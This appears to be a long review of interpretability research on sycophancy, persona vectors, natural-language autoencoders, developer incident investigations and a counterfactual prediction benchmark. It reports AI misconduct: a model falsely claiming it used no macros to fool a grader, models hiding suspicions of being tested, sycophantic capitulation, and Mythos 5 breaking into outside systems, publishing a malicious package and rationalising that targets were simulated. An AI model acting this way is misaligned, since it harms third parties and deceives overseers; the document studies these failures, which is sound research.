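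A signal for truth can also be mistaken for a signal for sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models questions that invite common misconceptions, then replied that the answer didn't seem right and asked if the model was sure. They trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it kept it. For one model, a probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate. That figure calls for some caution because the example conversations include the model's second reply, which in one case begins by apologising and praising the user for asking. A probe with access to this text might do very well by detecting apologies.

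Genadi and colleagues compared their direction with a "truthful" direction from earlier work to see whether theirs represented truth. Steering with the truthful direction made both the first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often the model gave in to pushback. The two directions were slightly opposed on average, with a cosine similarity of −0.22. These results are decent evidence that yielding to pushback and getting facts right are partly separate inside these models.

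Genadi and colleagues' published accuracy and sycophancy rates give little sign that steering also made the models too stubborn to correct real mistakes. Gemma corrected a wrong first answer after pushback on about 12% of all questions without steering and about 18% with it. For Llama, the figure went from about 12% to 11%. In one conversation, about whether *Tyrannosaurus rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans, steering stopped the model from changing its correct first answer, but the model still apologised for that answer before repeating it.

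### Separating the user's opinion from the answer

Even a signal that appears only when a model gives in to the user might be a consequence of that decision rather than a cause. If a model is about to answer "B" because the user suggested it, many components near the output will represent B, and altering them will change the answer. The same would happen if the model had chosen B on its own.

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) designed a control to help separate the effect of a user's opinion from the process of choosing an answer. Suppose a model correctly picks (D) helium in a multiple-choice question, but switches to B when the user says the answer is (B) hydrogen. In the control, the user offers no opinion, but the researchers swap the two letters, so helium is now (B) and the model correctly answers B. A component that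 matters in both versions probably has to do with choosing an answer, while one that matters only in the first probably has to do with the user's opinion.

They copied activations from the original question into each of the changed versions and measured how far this restored the original answer:

recovery = (Δ after copying − Δ changed) / (Δ original − Δ changed)

Here Δ is the model's score for the original letter minus its score for the new one. If Δ is 4 for the original question, −2 for the changed one and 1 after copying, the recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or one half.

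In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, copying had almost no effect on the exchanged letters until layer 17, but it began to work for the user's opinion at about layer 12. The opinion therefore seems to reach the final token several layers before the model selects an answer. Chen and colleagues traced it to a small set of early attention heads. Replacing the output of four of these heads with their output on the original question cut the rate of giving in from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads.

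Eight of the 10 most important early heads were the same as in the original format when the user described the wrong answer without naming it (as "the lightest and most abundant element"), and eight were also the same when the model answered in its own words. This makes it unlikely that the heads merely copy a letter. They also appear to exist before chat training, which seems to strengthen them, since the 10 strongest heads in the chat model had less than half as much effect in the base version.

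When the user only asked if the model was sure, just 4 of the top 10 heads were the same as when the user offered an alternative answer, and some of the others seemed to suppress the model's original correct answer. Genadi and colleagues studied this kind of pushback, so the two papers may largely describe different mechanisms even though both call the behaviour sycophancy. The importance of each form also varies by model. Asking if the model was sure changed 38.6% of the answers that Llama otherwise got reliably right, but only 0.8% of Gemma's.

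This is the strongest evidence so far for a mechanism of sycophancy, and it comes closest to measuring the share of failures that a mechanism explains. But the starting rate was 100% because the researchers had kept only the questions on which the model gave in to a wrong opinion, about a third of those it reliably answered. The four heads therefore account for most failures of one kind in one model, Llama, on multiple-choice science questions. Other forms of sycophancy, such as praise or agreement on matters of taste, may have other causes.

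The user in this experiment was also always wrong, so a model that ignored every user would have scored perfectly. Chen and colleagues checked that disabling the heads barely affected accuracy when the user offered no opinion. But the heads appear to carry what the user believes, and a model needs that information when the user is right and the model is wrong. A good further test would disable the heads on questions where this happens. If the model then ignored correct advice as readily as bad advice, the heads would be part of how it uses users' opinions in general.

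*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives some reason to expect this kind of overlap. Li and Subramani used automated methods to find the components responsible for six tasks, such as addition and logic, in five models. With one method, disabling a task's own components hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's components. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points. Many of the shared components were entire blocks of neurons, which do more varied work than a single attention head, so the result may not carry over to Chen and colleagues' heads. But it does show that components aren't necessarily specific to a behaviour just because disabling them makes it disappear.

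### Steering against prompts and random directions

Genadi and colleagues included both of the obvious baselines. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers that the model abandoned after pushback.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe's direction in attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
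| Probe's direction in residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Steering the attention heads beat both baselines in both models. In Llama, however, the random direction produced about a third of the improvement, even though it contained no information about sycophancy. In Gemma, the residual-stream probe detected sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy, but steering along its direction did not usefully reduce the behavior.

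The advantage shrank on other sets of questions. On general exam questions, steering reduced Llama's rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, and the instruction reduced it to 58.3%. On school science questions, steering changed Gemma's rate by less than one percentage point.

Changing the prompt also greatly reduced sycophancy in Buchan's experiment. The original prompt asked the model to act as a friend having a casual conversation, and the model agreed with 93% of the statements on sycophantic topics. Without steering, a neutral prompt reduced this rate to 5%, and a prompt asking for an expert's honest assessment reduced it to 2%. Steering under the casual prompt reduced the rate to 9% at the highest strength that still gave coherent answers. Steering also did more harm under the neutral prompt, where a lower strength reduced agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of only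 3% under the casual prompt. A developer mainly worried about this kind of agreement would do better to edit the prompt than to steer the model.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activation space that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for traits that included sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They instructed a model to display a trait in one set of replies and avoid it in another, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. The method is convenient because it requires only a description of the trait.

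Replies written under an instruction to flatter will probably differ from other replies in tone and enthusiasm as well as in agreement, and the vector may include all of these. For hallucination, a model told to make things up may be in a very different state from one that has mistaken a familiar name for a known fact. Steering with the vector could then increase or reduce invention even if the vector plays no part in hallucinations on ordinary prompts. Swapping in values from ordinary prompts, as Che and Li did, would help to settle whether it does.

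In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on such two-way comparisons. They had a model rewrite each neutral reply in three increasingly sycophantic steps, and in three steps in the opposite direction. They kept only the SAE features whose average activation rose steadily over the steps in one direction, reasoning that a feature that merely accompanies flattery is less likely to rise steadily.

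A classifier using these features sorted replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with 98.3% accuracy, and did at least as well on three new subject areas. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model used as a judge, scored 60% to 64%. But a classifier built from a simple two-way comparison also reached 98.3% on the original data and 90.0% to 96.7% on the new areas, so the gradual rewriting helped mainly on the new areas.

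The comparison with Gemini is also less impressive than it looks, because the correct label for each reply was simply the instruction that had produced it. Another Gemini model gave the "neutral" replies an average rating of 6 on a scale from −10 (extreme rejection) to 10 (extreme sycophancy). Many of them may therefore have been sycophantic, and a judge that labelled them that way would have been marked wrong. The classifier had learned to recognise the steps of the rewriting procedure, which is easier than detecting the sycophancy that users meet in practice.

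To test steering, the researchers scored replies to 50 prompts from 0 to 1, where lower is less sycophantic. The best of their ten versions scored 0.33, the same as the best prompt, while persona vectors scored 0.43. The other nine versions scored between 0.37 and 0.48, so the best version's lead over persona vectors may be partly luck. The score measures how often the replies validate the user, avoid being direct, or accept the user's framing. None of these behaviors shows whether the model has given up a correct answer, so the result has little bearing on the failures that Genadi and Chen traced to attention heads.

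## Case reports from developers' investigations of their own models

The studies of hallucination and sycophancy looked for signals inside finished models. A developer can also look for what went wrong in training, because it has the training data and earlier versions of the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published investigations in which they used interpretability tools to study faults in their own models. Like medical case reports, these accounts describe real problems, but readers can't tell whether the developers would have fixed them without the tools.

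### How an NLA learns to describe activations

The fullest set of cases comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used NLAs during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Call the model that writes the descriptions V and the one that rebuilds activations R. If z is V's description of an activation h, training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations, each scaled to length 1.

R learns by ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. V learns by reinforcement because it produces text, which can't be adjusted smoothly. Its reward rises as the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations falls, and training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely. For example, if h is (0.6, 0.8), a description from which R rebuilds (0.8, 0.6) has a squared distance of 0.08, and one from which R rebuilds (1, 0) has a squared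 distance of 0.80, so V learns to favour the first. A false detail doesn't lower V's reward if it doesn't affect what R rebuilds.

The summaries on which both models first trained may also introduce error. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one ended. After training on these guesses, the NLAs typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, about half of what they eventually explained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the guesses introduce unknown biases. A description may sound like a report of a thought partly because Opus 4.5 wrote in that style.

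### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. For one Russian reply, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

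They then looked at five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before it began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The NLA was therefore not mentioning foreign languages indiscriminately.

Little in the prompts suggested these languages, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

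The language-switching diagnosis is the best supported in the paper, because the faulty training examples exist whether or not the NLA's descriptions were accurate. It is less clear that these examples caused the switching. Training a model without them would test this, but the case study reports neither such a test nor a fix. An engineer might also have guessed the cause from the transcripts alone.

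### Weaker cases from the same audit

Automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one example, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result.

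To check this, the researchers made an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and the earlier answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did. This supports the explanation, but an attribution graph only estimates causal effects. The researchers could have tested the explanation further by using a sum too hard for the model to do without the tool. The case study does not describe a repair.

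The descriptions also referred to deception, which could have led to a more alarming diagnosis. These references appeared only at the misreported answer, not before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. This reading is sensible, though it depends on their judgement about which words in the descriptions to take seriously.

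In another case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly answered 48 to a problem even though its written reasoning kept arriving at the correct answer, 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers when they applied the NLA. This case is weaker evidence for the tool than the language case, because people who expect to find a memorised answer are more likely to read one into a loose description. The best check would again be to look for the faulty problem in the training data, and the best way to confirm a repair would be to train a model without that problem and see whether it answers 24.

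The audit of Claude Mythos Preview examined a case from training in which the model was supposed to complete a task without macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The NLA described this line as a trick to mislead the task's grader, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

The researchers tested this kind of reading on Opus 4.6 in an artificial setting. They asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered with the difference, as they had with the rabbit couplet. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The description had therefore picked up something that influenced the choice,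 which is a better result than making a model say a word from the edited description. But the effect depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment seemed impossible to reproduce through Anthropic's public service. The experiment also provides little evidence about what Mythos Preview was doing when it added the false line.

### Suspicions of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the NLA description of any of them referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% of those from a well-known programming benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

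With 50 descriptions per transcript, even rare errors add up. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would be counted by mistake. The comparison with ordinary conversations helps check for this, as does the finding that the rate generally fell when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. The method also missed suspicions that anyone reading the transcript would have caught. In a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, the method detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, because the random tokens seldom came from the sentence expressing it.

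### When the descriptions are false

The researchers studied false statements in NLA descriptions, which they call confabulations, by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the descriptions' claims about the input text and check them. Most of the false claims were related to the text's subject, and claims repeated across the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually worsened the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one did, but this effect was too noisy to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more of the same training probably won't solve the problem.

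These checks compare a claim about the input with the input itself, so they can't test a claim that the model suspects its user is Russian. NLAs may be more or less reliable about what the model suspects than about the text, and the researchers say their results apply only to the text. In practice, they look for repeated themes and then try to confirm them by another method.

An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Investigators have to choose which tokens to examine.

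### The automated audit

The case studies have no comparison group, but the paper's automated audit does. In it, agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with the hidden objective of pleasing reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA identified the objective in 12% to 15% of runs. Anthropic reports a rate of under 3% for agents without NLAs, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help in any configuration. They tended to reveal individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not their connection to reward models.

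This audit is therefore at least four times as likely to succeed with an NLA as without one, a much better ratio than most tools achieved on AuditBench. But at least 85% of the audits with an NLA still failed. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fictional Oxford study, searching worked well and NLAs gave no benefit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe NLAs as almost a distraction in that setting.

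Some of the researchers' choices also made the task easier for the NLA. They trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Output from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and an auditor facing an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended the grading rules from earlier work to credit evidence from a model's internals, because the old rules undervalued it. This change presumably favoured agents with an NLA.

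V might have brought up reward-model bias without reading it from the activation, because V started as a copy of the audited model and its weights contained what that model had learned from the documents about the Oxford study. A good control would be to give V activations from an ordinary model, or random vectors, and count how often it still mentions reward models. A developer who only wants to find the fault might not care where the answers came from, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the descriptions as evidence of what the audited model was representing at a particular moment.

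### OpenAI's provocative feature

OpenAI's best-known cases concern emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in many other ways. The researchers cause the narrow behaviour on purpose but not the broader one, so these faults fall between planted and natural. OpenAI used an SAE on GPT-4o and found a feature for a misaligned persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice, and found several related to a helpful assistant that were causally linked to good behaviour.

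Both investigations compared a model before and after the problematic training. The features that change most are not necessarily the ones that cause the fault, and a developer may have no earlier version to compare with. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore tried to find the responsible features using only the faulty model. They collected pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompts and estimated how much each feature contributed to each response:

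δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss. The loss is lower when the model gives the response a higher probability. Suppose moving one unit along d lowers the loss by 0.2, and the activation is 3 units further along d than average. Then δ is 0.6, the estimated increase in loss from resetting the feature to its average. A feature that could lower the loss by 0.5 per unit but is at its average has a δ of zero. This method is much like gradient-times-input for images, but uses SAE features instead of pixels.

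The researchers scored each feature by averaging δ over the prompt for each response, then subtracting the good response's average from the bad one's. They used 35 pairs from a model trained to give inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, a form of sycophancy. In each case, they then steered with the 100 highest-scoring features and compared them with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the faulty model and a normal one. More of the high-scoring features could increase or decrease the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also show the range of effects that random features usually have, so this is fairly good evidence that the scores help to find features that can change the behaviour.

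The same feature ranked first in both cases. When the researchers amplified it in a normal model, misalignment rose by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest increases from any feature they tested. They called it the "provocative" feature because it was associated with words such as "outrage" and "screaming".

The feature's strength does not make it a good diagnosis. Steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary text, which a grader would presumably mark as misaligned whatever had caused the original bad answers. Suppressing features in the faulty model is a more relevant test, and suppressing many of the high-scoring ones did reduce bad behaviour. But "the model is being provocative" doesn't explain why bad health information led to provocative behaviour, or when it will happen again. The post also doesn't compare these results with an instruction in the prompt, which would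 be the obvious first fix to try.

### Break-ins that Claude described as simulated

Investigations of real incidents are less open to selection, because developers have to explain whichever incidents occur. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

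In July, Anthropic attributed three of the incidents mainly to operational failures because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

Black-box experiments provided most of the evidence for the new diagnosis. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw the tool outputs from the incident one at a time and judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also edited the transcript and replayed it from chosen points. When they strengthened the signs of a real system just before the model committed to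 the PyPI plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful action about as often. When the edited transcript included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model did not use the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

The interpretability results were weaker. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the NLA's descriptions contained signs that the environment was real. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often NLA descriptions contain such signs when the environment really is simulated. Anthropic also used the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of token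 positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

NLAs also suggested that the model was rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (4%). Anthropic points out that the model was arguing in these answers that its situation was simulated, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise the text.

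Anthropic did have a comparison for another incident, which involved an internal research model. It found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but continued its task. It found no reliable signs in answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This looks more convincing, but the comparison group may have been small, since only 15 of the answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target did not continue the task. If signs of rationalisation occurred at the same rate of about 5%, a set of 15 answers would contain none nearly half the time.

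Anthropic calls the interpretability evidence inconclusive on its own and says it placed the most trust in written reasoning and follow-up answers. It found no single root cause. In a later simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. The most direct evidence about a remedy came when Anthropic continued training an intermediate version of Mythos 5 with more exercises that reward appropriate behaviour. That version's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

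A separate incident shows how much investigators can learn without looking inside a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute's own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), used simulated replications and direct questions, neither of which requires access to activations. It found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and often attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. These findings are close to Anthropic's diagnosis of the PyPI incident.

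### Good diagnoses and useful tools

A case report can be good evidence for a diagnosis without being good evidence for the tool that suggested it. The malformed training examples would exist even if the NLA had produced nine false leads before the right one. A developer deciding whether to use NLAs needs to know how many false leads there were and how long the researchers would have taken to find the problem by searching the training data directly. Published cases seldom include either, although Anthropic did report how often its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight.

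Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could choose which cases to show in the NLA paper, and the best one led to a specific mistake in the training data. When Anthropic had to explain the break-ins in its incident assessments, the same kind of tool produced hints that other methods had to support. The difference may have more to do with the questions than with the selection of cases, because an engineer can search the training data for a badly translated example but can't look up whether Mythos 5 believed its own account of the simulation.

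## Predicting what changes a naturally occurring behaviour

Case reports rarely show how much a tool contributed, and planted flaws may be unlike natural ones. Another approach is to study naturally occurring behaviours and judge each explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the behaviour changes when the prompt changes. Anyone who can run the model can check these predictions. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three interpretability tools on more than a thousand such predictions. None of the tools led to better predictions than just reading the transcript. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, and three had worked on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

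### Counterfactual simulatability

Researchers call this standard counterfactual simulatability. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models' explanations of their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model works. In a real case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that it wasn't hard to find pork belly there.

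Chen and colleagues used two measures:

precision = correct predictions / all predictions that the explanation supports

generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions those predictions are about

The researchers also measured generality, because a very precise explanation is of little use if it supports predictions about only a few similar questions. On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, and more plausible explanations were not more precise. Bad explanations did score lower on precision. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision was 38.2%, compared with 83.4% for ordinary explanations of the same kind.

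A precision of 80% is hard to interpret on its own, because people might predict many of the answers without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a predictor P make each prediction twice:

without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)

with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

Here x is the original question, y is the model's answer, x′ is the changed question, and e is the explanation. The explanation's uplift is the improvement from the first prediction to the second. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes the same comparison with both people and language models as predictors. Researchers can test an interpretability tool this way by using its output as e.

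### How CHIVE finds and explains behaviours

Earlier tests mostly used narrow settings, such as a hint that researchers had planted in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues wanted varied behaviours whose causes nobody knew in advance, so they built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. CHIVE samples 30 replies to each prompt from the model under study. The main evaluation used 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
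2. Claude Opus 4.6 screens the replies for unexpected behaviour. It keeps behaviours that occur in at least 30% of replies to a prompt, and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising each one.
3. An agent investigates the behaviour with about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and samples 30 new replies, and another model answers the same yes-or-no question about every reply.
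4. A judge verifies the investigation by scoring how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. CHIVE keeps those that score at least 8 out of 10.

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The value of "random" is at least 0 and less than 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The agent also tried other edits:

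| Edit to the prompt | Replies with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the program | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

The agent concluded that the two names together made Gemma expect a range ending at "max". This is convincing, but the agent also treated the last result as evidence that Gemma wasn't avoiding mention of a bug, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues didn't treat the agents' explanations as ground truth and scored the tools only on the measured effects of edits.

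### Labelling the claims

The researchers took up to two true and two false claims from each investigation. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points, in either direction. The researchers labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they left out claims in between. Renaming both of Gemma's parameters gives a true claim (a change of 83 points), and removing the rest of the program gives a false one (6 points). Asking for bugs gives neither, because the change was 44 points.

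The gap between 15 and 50 helps to prevent wrong labels. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 replies has a standard deviation of about 13 points from chance alone:

√(0.5 × 0.5/30 + 0.5 × 0.5/30) ≈ 0.13

Chance is therefore very unlikely to produce a change of 50 points. A claim judged false may still describe a modest effect, but an effect of 30 points or more would usually produce a measured change of more than 15.

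Including false claims also makes the test much harder to game, because without them a predictor could get every answer right by always saying that the edit matters. The false claims are plausible, since each one comes from an edit that the investigating agent thought worth trying.

Karvonen and colleagues then removed claims whose cause was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose result did not repeat. This reduced the Gemma set from 4,433 claims to 1,294, of which 682 were true and 612 false.

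### No uplift from three tools

The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. It read the transcript and a claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In some versions of the test, it could also call one tool up to five times. It could ask an activation oracle about any part of the transcript, or choose up to 32 tokens per call and receive an NLA's descriptions or the 15 strongest SAE features at each. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. These are the AUROCs:

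| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

All nine scores with a tool are lower than the corresponding score without one. Most of the differences are tiny, but the NLA and the SAE lowered Gemini's scores considerably.

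On AuditBench, agents often used their tools badly, so Karvonen and colleagues checked whether better use would help here. They varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the tokens per call from 16 to 64. Across these settings, the tools changed Opus 4.8's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. For short transcripts, they also gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, which didn't help. Nor did having Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight.

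The result also held for a second model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 unfiltered Gemma claims. The test could have missed a very small benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools affected the predictor's answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones. In more than four fifths of these cases, it switched to saying that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, for an overall loss of about two points.

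Two of the researchers' examples suggest how this happens. In both, the predictor took the absence of a cause from the NLA's descriptions as evidence that the edit would not matter. In the first, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for a chatbot. The claim was that reminding Gemma that the chatbot must reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor correctly lowered the claim's probability from 50% to 25%. In the second, Gemma read a headline about an actor who "gave the crew more than expected" and invented a story about charity. The description at "crew" didn't mention charity, so the predictor concluded that changing the word would have no effect, but replacing "crew" with "fans" removed the behaviour.

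NLA descriptions hardly ever state a cause, so the absence of a stated cause is only weak evidence against it. They usually mention both the part of the prompt that the edit changes and the behaviour itself, but not the connection between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, a judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only three, or 0.6%. Only 0.02% of the descriptions that the predictor had requested contained such a statement. Checking every token of the transcripts raised the share of claims with an explicit statement only to 1.2%.

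Weaker clues were more common. Another judge found at least one such clue for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. But these clues seem to repeat what the transcript shows. Adding them to predictions based on the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

Sometimes the descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma once filled in the name of a Twitch streamer, "xqc", when the user had not named anyone. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and the predictor had noticed this from the transcript. But the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma was recalling a celebrity and lowered, from 56% to 32%, its probability that changing the default setting would eliminate the behaviour. The change did eliminate it.

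*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a reason to expect these problems: a description can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it without explaining what the activation does. The paper contrasts this with an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced an internal "Texas" feature with one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The changed answer is evidence that the feature influenced the output, whereas a description containing the word "Texas" would not be.

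A tool that only reconstructs the input can't help CHIVE's predictor, which already has the exact text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) controlled for input reconstruction by training a separate model to reconstruct the input from activations, then comparing the tools' answers with answers based on the reconstruction alone.

### Generating hypotheses and choosing between them

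A common defence of these tools is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses for researchers to test by other methods. To examine this, Karvonen and colleagues revisited four case studies from the NLA paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and asked for their five best hypotheses. Both models' training data ended before the NLA paper appeared. The table shows how often, in ten attempts, the cause the NLA was credited with finding was the model's first guess or among its first three.

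| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in the wrong language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignoring a wrong tool result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme ahead | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Altogether, the first guess was right in 57 of 80 attempts, and one of the first three was right in 74. Even for the replies in the wrong language, which had looked like the best case for NLAs, Opus 4.1's first guess identified the mistake in the training data in nine attempts out of ten.

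This test probably makes guessing the causes look somewhat easier than it is. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions and may have included details that hinted at them. Lindsey and colleagues also published the rhyme-planning result in 2025, possibly early enough for it to be in the models' training data. Even so, the results weaken the claim that investigators needed an NLA to think of these causes.

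They also don't contradict AuditBench, where agents often failed to think of the right hypothesis. Those agents had to discover a model's odd behaviour, whereas the guessers started with a description of it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may help with discovery, for instance by flagging strange descriptions across thousands of transcripts.

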